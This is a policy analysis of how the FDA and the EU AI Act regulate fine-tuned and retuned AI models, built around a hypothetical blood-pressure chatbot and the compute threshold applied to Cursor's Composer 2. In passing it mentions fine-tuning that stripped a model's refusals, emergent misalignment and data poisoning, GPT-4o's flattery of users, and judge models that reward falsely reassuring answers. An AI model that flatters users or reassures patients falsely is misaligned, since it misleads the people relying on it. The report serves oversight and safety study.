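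A manufacturer can also depart from a plan by making a listed change in a way the plan doesn't cover. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the agreed way of establishing the right answer) from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new application. If a company goes ahead without a required application, its device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Deciding not to make a planned change is not a departure. Changing the plan itself usually requires another application, because the FDA expects such changes to generally have a significant effect on safety or effectiveness.

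### A chatbot retuned every quarter

None of the FDA's six worked examples is a chatbot. Suppose a company sells one to adults who take blood pressure tablets. It answers questions about their medicines and tells them when a symptom needs urgent care. Assume the law treats it as a device and the company has included a plan in its application for authorisation. Each quarter, doctors and pharmacists judge 5,000 new pairs of answers, and the company trains the chatbot on their preferences using DPO. The plan might work as follows.

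1. Describe the change. "Make the answers more helpful" is too vague to test. The company could instead promise to reduce unnecessary referrals to a pharmacist on a fixed list of subjects, while recognising urgent symptoms at least as well as before, within a stated margin.

2. Fix the data rules. The protocol would cover which conversations the company may use, how many clinicians judge each pair, their qualifications and instructions, and what happens when they disagree. The FDA already asks device makers similar questions about the experts who label X-rays.

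3. Fix the training. The company would name the exact starting model and reference model, and set limits on the penalty β, the length of training and the number of parameters it may change. The FDA's questions on retraining mention loss functions and training settings, so a reviewer could ask for all of this.

4. Test the new version. The company runs it on conversations that its developers have never seen and compares the results with those of the original chatbot and last quarter's version. The plan should also limit how many candidates the company can test. A candidate exactly at the failing limit might have a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the company could test ten such candidates and release any that passed, the chance of at least one passing would be about 22%, even with fresh test data for each.

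5. Release it, watch it and reverse it if necessary. The FDA asks whether a manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. This is easier for a chatbot on the company's own servers than for software installed in hundreds of hospitals, provided the company keeps the old parameters. The plan could require a rollback if, say, clinicians reviewing real conversations find more than a set number of missed emergencies in a week. A rollback doesn't help a patient who has already followed bad advice.

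Much of the scheme therefore suits preference training. It has a reviewer examine the tuning procedure and also requires evidence about the resulting model, which the tuning materials alone often can't provide.

### Open-ended answers

The tests are harder to write for the chatbot than for the intensive care alarm. An alarm either sounds or doesn't, and experts can decide afterwards whether it should have. A question about ibuprofen has many acceptable answers and many bad ones, and an answer can be entirely accurate but leave out the one fact that matters to the patient.

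Clinicians can't grade tens of thousands of these answers every quarter, so the company would probably use another language model as a judge. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's guidance on change plans calls for justified reference standards and separate test data but sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The agency's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices doesn't specify what evidence should support a change that a judge has selected.

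This gap matters more when the company uses similar models to choose the training answers and to grade the test. If both models favor reassuring answers, the chatbot becomes more reassuring and its score rises, even if it now reassures people who need emergency care. Using a judge model from a different company may not solve the problem. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites evidence that judges from different model families share errors, though much of that evidence comes from preprints. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change selected by a judge model under the plan's protocol. That seems a sensible minimum for a product that advises patients directly.

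Retuning can also change behaviour unintentionally. The FDA expects manufacturers to test specifications that a change might affect indirectly, which is manageable when a device has a few measurable functions, but retuning a chatbot could affect too many behaviours to list. Preference data about blood pressure tablets might change how the chatbot responds to a patient who mentions suicide, so the company needs to test that too. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 relevant conversations, it would need about 30,000 such conversations with no failures.

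The limit on intended use is also harder to enforce for a chatbot. The maker of the intensive care alarm can leave its program's new predictive ability switched off until the FDA has reviewed it, but a chatbot's users can find a new ability by asking. If retuning makes the chatbot more willing to interpret a photograph of a rash, patients may use it for that whatever the label says. The company would need tests showing that the chatbot still declines requests outside its intended use, as well as tests of the answers it is supposed to give.

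### No agreed measure of values

Clinicians agree on how to define diagnostic sensitivity, but they have no agreed standard for how frank a chatbot should be, or how far it should defer to a patient who understands a risk and wants to take it anyway.

Suppose the clinicians who judge answers this quarter prefer cautious ones, next quarter's clinicians prefer fuller ones, and the share of ibuprofen questions the chatbot refers to a pharmacist falls from 45% to 20%. Both versions pass because they state the facts correctly and catch the same number of emergencies. A patient who uses the chatbot in both quarters still gets noticeably different advice, because different clinicians chose the answers.

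A plan could limit this by requiring the referral rate to stay between, say, 25% and 35%. That is easy to test, but someone has to choose the range, and the FDA's standard of safety and effectiveness may not provide a reason to prefer one range over another. The company could ask patients, or publish the range and let hospitals decide whether to buy the product. These are reasonable ways to choose, but the FDA could not check the result against an accepted clinical standard.

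A plan can therefore control a model's values where they have measurable clinical consequences, such as missed emergencies or dangerous drug combinations, along with any other trait for which the company writes a test. It gives little protection against a change in character that nobody thought to measure, like the flattery in GPT-4o that OpenAI's evaluations did not track.

### Permission for one device

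Each of these plans applies only to the device it was authorised with, which is their most important feature for the argument about separate review. The FDA treats an authorised plan as a technological characteristic of that device. If the blood pressure company builds a second chatbot, for people with diabetes, it needs a new authorisation and a new plan, even if it uses the same clinicians, training code and base model. The first company's plan also gives no permission to another company that copies the procedure.

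FDA staff explained in the webinar that a plan applies only to the version of the device that the agency authorised it with. If the manufacturer significantly modifies the device in a way that the plan doesn't cover, it must apply again and re-establish the plan for the new version. Replacing the chatbot's base model would almost certainly be such a change unless the plan specifically provided for it. A promise to use whatever base model is best next year would be hard to reconcile with the FDA's preference for specific, testable changes.

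When a device has been changed under a plan, the statute requires companies that use it as a predicate to compare their products with the version the FDA authorised before those changes. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

When a manufacturer proposes a new plan for a largely unchanged device, the FDA concentrates on the plan but does not review it alone, according to a footnote in the 2024 guidance. The agency still treats the plan as a significant change to a particular device and decides whether the device and plan together are safe and effective. The scheme is therefore a good precedent for reviewing a tuning procedure in advance, but a poor one for certifying a tuning method and letting developers use it wherever they like.

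### How often companies use plans

Few manufacturers have used the option. In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues looked for these plans among 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 devices (5.4%) had one, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek and colleagues suggest that the low use may be a missed opportunity to improve devices and that manufacturers face unidentified barriers.

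*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher rate for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had plans. If both counts are right, about two-thirds of the plans found across all three years came from 2024. The two studies may have counted devices differently, but plans were uncommon in both, even though the FDA has authorised many AI devices. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* found 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list, with decisions up to June 2026, though later versions of the same product can appear as separate entries.

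Public information about the plans is also incomplete. The table shows how many of the authorised plans reported each element, based on figures from the study by Dabek and colleagues, as cited by Eglovitch.

| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

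More than a quarter of the plans lacked at least one element in the public record. The FDA may have seen the missing material, because manufacturers can keep trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of public summaries. But a hospital deciding whether to accept an update has only the public version, and a summary that mentions a protocol may not describe it in enough detail to be useful.

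The summaries also often give little information about who was in the data. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 43.5% of the summaries for the 168 devices from 2024 reported patients' sex and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. Without these figures, an outsider can't judge whether a device worked equally well for different groups before its maker began retraining it. For a chatbot, the public would also need to know who judged the answers and what instructions they followed, which a summary for an X-ray program doesn't need to include.

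### Changes fixed in advance in Europe

The United States leaves medical AI to its device regulator. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that a medical AI product in the EU can come under both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems in many sectors.

Under the device regulation, a manufacturer manages changes through its quality system, supervised by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before they go on sale. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the EU's guidance on significant changes, MDCG 2020-3, applies only to older devices that remain on the market under transitional rules. A company with a newly certified chatbot therefore can't use that guidance as a general test of whether retraining counts as a significant change.

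The AI Act comes closer to the American plan. After a substantial modification, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. It exempts changes that the provider defined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. The blood pressure company could describe its quarterly retuning there, along with the data rules, tests and limits from its American plan, and avoid repeating the assessment each time.

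*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be. One assessor might accept "quarterly retraining on clinicians' preferences," while another might want the full protocol. The FDA's guidance is the most developed model for filling this gap, and US, Canadian and UK regulators published joint principles for such plans in 2023, but EU assessors don't have to follow either.

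The exception also applies only to the AI Act. The device regulation has no direct equivalent of the Act's "substantial modification", so a retuning that needs no new assessment under the Act may still need the notified body's agreement under the device rules. A company that sells the same chatbot in the United States and the EU could specify one retuning procedure in advance and still have to justify it separately under US device rules, the EU device regulation and the AI Act.

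## Medical devices: a separate confidential file for the base model

A change plan covers updates that the device's own manufacturer makes. But many companies will build medical chatbots on another developer's language model, which that developer updates for reasons unrelated to medicine. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which raises a partial remedy in which the model's developer could give the agency a confidential file about the model, and companies that build devices on the model could refer to that file in their own applications.

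The FDA published the paper to gather early opinions. It is not draft or final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came years later.

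### Another company's model inside the device

The FDA uses the term "foundation model" for a general-purpose AI system that others adapt to particular tasks, which usually means more than a base model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the most detailed published summary of the master file idea, lists refusals and content policies among the traits that a device may take from its foundation model. These traits come largely from the original developer's tuning. In effect, the FDA draws the line by company rather than by stage of training, so the original developer's tuning counts as part of the foundation model and whatever the device maker adds counts as part of the device.

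The device maker may know little about how the foundation model was trained, how its developer tested it, or where it fails. Public documents are getting less helpful. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that developers' average disclosure score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from new indicators and from companies rated for the first time, such as DeepSeek and xAI. But developers disclosed least about training compute, training data and what happens after release, and a device reviewer would want to know about at least the last two.

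The foundation model may also change after the device goes on sale. A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers controls when the model changes. A company that sends its patients' questions to a developer's servers may suddenly get a new version, or may have to redo its tuning when the developer retires the old one.

Suppose the maker of the blood pressure chatbot tunes a hosted model. In conversations where an urgent symptom sounds mild, the original model recommends urgent care 62% of the time. The company's preference training adds 3 to the log-odds, which raises the figure to 97%. The model's developer then releases a version that raises fewer false alarms, because ordinary users had complained about them, and the new model recommends urgent care in only 31% of these conversations. If the company repeats its tuning and again adds 3 to the log-odds, the chatbot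 recommends urgent care 90% of the time. It now misses 10% of these cases instead of 3%, even though the developer has good reason to call its update an improvement.

### How a master file works

Drug regulators have long had a way to review a component whose maker wants to keep its methods secret. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, explained it to MedTech Dive with the example of a gel capsule. The capsule's manufacturer doesn't want to tell drug companies exactly what is in it or how it is made, but the FDA needs this information to assess a drug that comes in the capsule. The manufacturer therefore sends the details to the FDA in a master file and authorises particular drug companies to refer to it. When one of them applies for approval, the FDA's reviewers can read the file without the drug company having to see it.

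The FDA already runs a master file programme for devices, and foundation model developers could use it. If twenty companies built devices on one model, its developer would write one file and issue twenty authorisations, instead of negotiating twenty disclosures or refusing them all. Platform providers, which sell access to models, could also file.

The idea predates the paper. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by a firm that prepares device applications, the FDA's minutes of a 2024 meeting include a suggestion to use a master file for a model inside another company's device. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) makes a similar case for AI models used in drug development, whose developers may be unable or unwilling to give drug companies enough access.

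The table shows some of the contents that Hall Render lists, applied to the blood pressure chatbot.

| Possible content | What an FDA reviewer could learn | What the reviewer would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the training data | Which kinds of medical text the developer used | What the chatbot company's own data changed |
| Results on health benchmarks, including by patient group | Which subjects and patients the model handles badly | Whether the tuned chatbot does better or worse |
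| Known limitations and failure modes | Which faults to look for, such as false reassurance | Whether the chatbot's safeguards catch them |
| Safety guardrails | Which requests the model is meant to refuse | Whether the refusals survive further tuning |
| Commitments on updates | How much warning device makers will get | What each update does to the chatbot |

The list also includes the model's architecture, its supported uses and whether it keeps logs for auditors. It omits preference data, reward models and training settings, although "training data provenance" could be read to cover preference data. Innolitics describes the contents as model card or system card information, an expanded, confidential version of what developers already publish. The FDA would learn a fair amount from such a file about how the model performs, but much less about how its developer gave it its values.

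The guardrails row is the weakest because the file describes the foundation model before the device maker changes it, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as it did in the Llama 2 model retrained in Traditional Chinese. The file is therefore most informative about devices whose makers use prompts and document libraries without changing the model's parameters.

Another difficulty is that the file would be confidential, so the FDA could read it but the device maker could not unless its contract gave it access. Suppose the file discloses that the model tends to reassure patients who describe their chest pain as indigestion. The FDA's reviewer would know to ask about this, but the company that has to design a safeguard may not know about it. Requiring that device makers receive a shorter version, with the failure modes but not the trade secrets, would fix most of this problem.

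### Updates to the underlying model

Question 24 of the paper's 26 is how device makers should detect and assess changes a developer makes to its foundation model. Covington reports that the possible mechanisms include contracts and technical controls. A contract might require the developer to give 90 days' notice and keep the old version running in the meantime, and a technical control might fix the device to one version of the model. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate both kinds of protection now. The commitment to give notice could go into the master file, where the FDA would see it, but the file is voluntary, so the commitment's value would depend on what makes the developer keep it.

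Once a manufacturer knows of an update, it could repeat the tests it ran before the device went on sale and compare the results. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the options the FDA is considering for regulating such changes. For some changes, the manufacturer might only need to keep a record in its quality system, while others might need the agency's authorisation first. A predetermined change control plan could cover some of the changes in between, if the manufacturer can predict them.

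Monitoring would have to detect unannounced updates. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. In 2024 Innolitics proposed rerunning a performance test every night to detect a cloud provider's unannounced change. Suppose such a test uses 1,000 new conversations and the chatbot normally misses the urgent symptom in 5% of them. Chance alone would put the number of misses between about 37 and 63 on 95% of nights. If an update doubled the miss rate, the company would see roughly 100 misses the next morning. If it raised the rate to 6%, the company would see about 60, which is within the normal range, and would have no reason to investigate until the higher counts had persisted for some time.

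These questions matter more because the FDA is considering whether to accept greater uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist at a law firm, doubts that the agency would make this trade. She points out that the FDA has offered it before, in guidance on other devices, but has been reluctant to make it. She also thinks that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, whereas the proposals for review before sale appear to fit existing processes. If she is right, the FDA could accept master files well before it could require anyone to monitor the models they describe.

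### What the device maker still has to prove

A master file would not authorise the foundation model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective, with its own settings, users and purpose. The FDA's proposed assessment would likewise test the device as patients or doctors will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone", in the words Innolitics quotes.

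The paper's risk scheme is one reason for keeping a separate file. The scheme rates each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A single foundation model could recommend hydrocortisone for poison ivy in one product, which carries little risk, and tell a diabetic how to adjust insulin in another, which carries considerable risk. A risk rating therefore can't go in the model's file, because the model has no risk level until a product uses it for a specific function.

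The assessment is modelled on how doctors qualify. Testers would first run the device through benchmarks that check, for example, whether it recognises emergencies and stays within its intended scope. They would then confirm the results with real patient data or in clinical settings. Graders would have to be independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer, and Innolitics reports that this would also apply to a language model used as a grader. Another OpenAI model, for example, could presumably not grade a chatbot built on GPT-6.2.

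A master file would spare developers repeated disclosures and help reviewers decide what to test. Every device maker would still have to test its finished product, so the file would save less work than it might seem to.

Some companies design their devices to depend less on the foundation model. Innolitics points to a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, in which a language model conducts the conversation and a fixed protocol operates behind it. In such a design, a new version of the language model could misinterpret a patient's answer, but it couldn't change the protocol. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had not yet authorised a device that uses generative AI. The two accounts may differ over what counts as such a device.

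### Responses to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Much of the published reaction is about risk categories and responsibility, and relates only indirectly to master files.

The US Chamber of Commerce represents both foundation model providers and device manufacturers, and drew on feedback from both. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports the two-axis scheme as a guide to evidence but opposes using it as a new classification system. It also wants the FDA to assess how well a device performs specific tasks in its intended use, and objects to broad claims of "competency". That position would limit what a master file could contribute, because its benchmark results would be evidence of general medical ability and not of a particular product's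 performance.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the tools' makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is a persuasive argument against making doctors responsible, but it is less clear how it applies when a device has two makers. The company that sells the chatbot knows how patients use it, while the foundation model's developer knows how the model was trained and what is about to change. The FDA's scheme would require the chatbot company to prove safety but would not require the model's developer to disclose what it knows.

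Device makers had given MedTech Dive their views in September. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the paper and said that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules, or bad actors and a backlash against them. Elad Walach of Aidoc, which makes radiology software, called guidance specific to generative AI helpful but not critical. Neither discussed the confidential files in the remarks MedTech Dive published.

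Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. Master files would not provide that oversight for general-purpose assistants. A patient who asks one about chest pain is using the same foundation model that a medical device would use, but with no device maker involved, no one applies to the FDA and no one has a reason to read the file.

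Developers might still choose not to file. The FDA acknowledges this problem in question 25, which refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks a file could become a selling point, because a device maker choosing between two similar models would prefer the one that made its application easier. That gives developers that want hospital business a reason to file, but the incentive is probably weak for a developer that earns only a tiny part of its revenue from medical customers. Such a developer may also hesitate to put its failure modes and update promises on record with a federal agency.

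### Whether a tuning supplier could file

Under the FDA's idea, the foundation model gets a reusable file, and the agency reviews the customisation anew in each finished device. Advocates of a reusable approval for tuning want nearly the opposite. The FDA's arrangement fits the technical evidence better, because many devices share one foundation model, while the effect of a given tuning depends on the model it is applied to. The file only provides information, so even the foundation model receives no approval.

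But the arrangement treats the same tuning differently depending on who does it. A laboratory that tunes its model on clinicians' judgements and sells the result to device makers can describe that work in its own file, whereas a chatbot company that does the same tuning has to describe it in the FDA application for its chatbot. A specialist supplier might also train an adapter to recognise urgent symptoms and sell it to six chatbot companies without wanting to show any of them its training data, which would put it in much the same position as the capsule manufacturer.

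The summaries of the paper mention only foundation model developers and platform providers as possible filers. But other parts of the FDA already accept or are considering files for similar material. Draft guidance from its drug centre would let companies file software that they use across several drug-device combination products, according to Citeline's *FDA's Drug Center Permits Some Combo Product Software To Be Submitted*. The FDA has also sought comments on "model master files" for the modelling and simulation that support generic drug applications. Although neither precedent involves a language model, both suggest that the supplier's adapter could qualify as a component.

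The supplier's file could describe the clinicians, their instructions, the preference pairs and the training settings. Otherwise, the FDA would have to request this information from a chatbot company that doesn't have it. The file would also have to report the adapter's results for each foundation model separately. If the supplier supports three foundation models and each has four releases a year, it has twelve pairings to build and test annually, before any chatbot company adds its own prompt or documents. Each release would also make part of the file out of date, so the supplier needs the same advance notice from developers that device makers do.

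A chatbot company that bought the adapter would then refer the FDA to two confidential files, one from the foundation model's developer and one from the adapter's supplier. Unless its contracts gave it access, the company could read neither file, and its only evidence of how the two components behave together would be its own tests of the finished chatbot.

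## The EU AI Act: when a fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties

Under the FDA's ideas, the company that sells a medical chatbot has to prove it safe, whoever trained or tuned the underlying model. The EU AI Act instead lets duties move between companies. Most duties fall on the provider of a model or finished system, and a company that changes someone else's model or system enough can become a provider itself. For general-purpose models, the European Commission judges whether a change is enough mainly by how much computation it took. For systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the test is what the change did.

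### Modifying a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission includes any model that generates language and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

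No article of the Act settles when a company that tunes such a model becomes its provider. Two recitals come closest. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, and they guide courts but create no duties. Under recital 97, modifying or fine-tuning a model may produce a new one, and recital 109 would limit a provider's duties after a modification to the modification itself. Hacker and Holweg point out that recital 109 could apply only to the original developer. They read it as covering anyone who tunes a model, partly because the original developer often doesn't know about the tuning. Otherwise, a company could tune a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result. Their reading seems better, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

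The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also rest on the wider reading. They are not binding, but they explain how the Commission will enforce the Act. A downstream developer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

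That list does not include a model's values. Tuning that makes an assistant more flattering, or changes its politics, need not change what it can do or how many tasks it can handle. Such tuning would then count only if it significantly changed the systemic risk, a term the Act reserves for large-scale harm connected with the most capable models.

The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, but later summaries give other dates. BioDiritto's *EU* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, says the Commission enacted them in November 2025, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in April and July 2026. The European Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still shows the July 2025 date and now offers the text in all 24 official languages, so the later dates probably reflect formal steps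 or translations, not a new version.

A downstream developer that does become a provider has to document only its own modification, including the new data sources. Its copyright policy and public summary also cover only the data it added. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring separate documentation of tuning. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request the documentation, but it doesn't approve the tuning.

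The limit matters less if the original model carries systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model does too, and the downstream developer takes on the duties to notify, evaluate and reduce risk. The developer can hardly evaluate its modification in isolation, since the risk comes from the whole model.

### The one-third threshold in numbers

For dense language models, in which every parameter helps process every token, the guidelines' annex estimates compute with a formula that BioDiritto reproduces:

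training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to run the model and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold for a fine-tuner to take on a developer's duties is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

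If a company tunes this model on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, it uses 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP. That is 1/50,000 of the threshold, yet 100 million tokens is plenty of data to change a model's values. Perplexity reversed the political censorship in DeepSeek-R1 with 40,000 examples, or 80 million tokens if each example had 2,000. The insecure-code dataset that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned had only 6,000 examples.

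If a downstream developer can't be expected to know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the European Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. The table applies these thresholds to a model with 70 billion parameters.

| What the downstream developer knows | Threshold (FLOP) | Tuning data needed to pass it |
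|---|---|---|
| Original took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion tokens |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion tokens |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 trillion tokens |

In this example, not knowing the original model's compute lowers the threshold by a factor of 63, so a downstream developer close to the lower threshold has a strong reason to find out the figure. Ordinary tuning would still be far below the threshold, since even the lowest one in the table is about 800 times the compute needed to tune on 100 million tokens.

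The Commission planned to review a compute threshold in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by the news service MLex. If the review raised the 10^25 figure, the fallback for models with systemic risk would also rise.

The final guidelines also leave a gap that the Commission's consultation draft would have closed. As Hacker and Holweg describe the draft, a downstream developer would also have become a provider if its training took the combined total past 10^25 FLOP. The final section on modifications has no such rule. A company could add 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, which would take the total past 10^25 with only a sixth of the original compute. The Commission could still argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly, but the one-third indicator would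 count against that argument.

### A modification large enough to count

Cursor's Composer 2 is a rare case that probably passes the threshold. Cursor launched the coding model in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. After users spotted references to Kimi, Cursor's Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for roughly 25% of the total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

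A modification exceeds a third of the original model's compute when it makes up more than a quarter of the combined total. Cursor's share was about three quarters, so its training used roughly three times as much compute as the original model, or nine times the threshold. Cursor put its share for the later Composer 2.5 at 85%, which means that training used 17 times the threshold.

Robinson gave proportions but no FLOP count, which can be roughly estimated. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) by the Cursor Research Team. If Moonshot trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the base and about 1.7 × 10^25 for Cursor's training. Cursor's own compute would then have passed the 10^25 mark for systemic risk, even though the base model was below it.

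The harder legal question is whether a coding model is general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg report that the Commission's preliminary approach treated models that can only write code as narrow, and they object that such models can affect everything from trading systems to medical devices. The final guidelines classify code as text, and their examples of narrow models, such as speech transcribers and chess programs, don't include a coding model. Composer 2 also began as a general model, and Cursor lists answering questions and writing plans among its uses. It would be odd if training a general model harder on software took it outside the rules, but Cursor could still argue that Composer 2 is not general-purpose.

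Cursor reports that training improved Composer 2's results even when the team counted the best of several attempts. This suggests that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before, whereas some research has found that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

Cursor also rewarded good communication and coding style, and penalised habits such as creating to-do lists and leaving them unfinished. It watched for new habits during training, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and sometimes added rewards to correct them. If Cursor is a provider, its documentation should cover these rewards along with the rest of the training. But that duty would arise from the amount of compute Cursor used to train programming skill, so another company could apply the same behavioural rewards to Kimi K2.5 in a short training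 run without having to document them.

### The original developer's own tuning

The one-third rule doesn't apply to a model's original developer. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run and includes everything that its provider, or someone acting for the provider, does to it afterwards. The European Commission says that developers build models in overlapping steps, such as distillation, quantisation and merging parameters, so it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that only the final version states that the compute threshold applies only to downstream actors.

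The original developer's duties apply however little it tunes the model. It must keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's life. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must also assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at intervals and before key decisions. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users would fall under these duties, although flattery might not count as a systemic risk. The developer would not have to submit a new notification, because the update wouldn't make GPT-4o a new model.

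SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. If so, the guidelines, read literally, would treat GPT-4o and the GPT-5 series as one model, which reached the market in May 2024. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance, so OpenAI could argue that GPT-5 gets this longer deadline, even though it was released on 7 August 2025. The Commission seems unlikely to accept this, but its definition of a model gives the argument some support.

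When a customer tunes a model through the developer's paid service, it is unclear who made the modification, because the customer chooses the data while the developer runs the training and keeps the parameters. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case assessment, though the Commission suggests in a footnote that control over the parameters may be an important factor. If the developer made the modification, every customer's tuning is part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer has to include it in its documentation and risk assessment, however small it is. If the customer made it, nobody has to document it below the one-third threshold.

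A third company's involvement further complicates the case of Composer 2. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a hosted training platform run by Fireworks AI. Moonshot was clearly not the modifier, because it had released the parameters openly and no longer controlled what happened to them. Cursor directed the training, so it is a much more plausible provider than Fireworks AI, which supplied the machines.

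### The case for a compute test and its critics

The Commission chose to measure compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because one figure reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. The threshold is relative because training a large model on a given dataset takes more compute than training a small one. Under a fixed limit, the same tuning data could put a large model over the limit but not a small one.

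The European Commission also expects modifications this large to change the model noticeably enough to justify new documentation, and to use enough data to raise copyright questions. If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission expects that its developer can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will affect that risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as forward-looking. In its published answers to common questions, it says the high threshold supports innovation because most companies can tune models without taking on a provider's duties.

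The point about foreseeability implies that the original developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and allow for them in its own risk assessment. That is reasonable for some risks. For example, a developer that releases a model's parameters knows that people will try to remove its refusals, and it can test how easily they succeed. But emergent misalignment surprised researchers, and fine-tuning on only a few thousand examples was enough to cause it. The Act also doesn't require the original developer to assess such risks for models without systemic risk.

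Hacker and Holweg make the same criticism. They cite emergent misalignment and data poisoning (an attacker planting harmful training examples) as evidence that small interventions can greatly change a model's risks. Compute also does not measure changes made without training, such as a new system prompt or document library.

They consider a strict alternative, which would treat every round of fine-tuning as substantial unless tests showed that the model's risks had stayed essentially the same. This fits the Act's focus on risk, but they think it would burden small companies too heavily. They propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured look at what could go wrong. It is based on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, frequent and hard to detect they are. A company would become a provider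 if it passed the compute threshold or if the scan found major new risks, unless it had extensive evidence to the contrary.

In their example of the model that falsely accused a law professor, a scan of the tuning data would have flagged the danger, so the company would have become a provider regardless of how much compute it used. Tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would pass too, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably would not. They would apply the ordinary duties after a significant change in any risk relevant to the Act, and the heavier duties only after a change in systemic risk.

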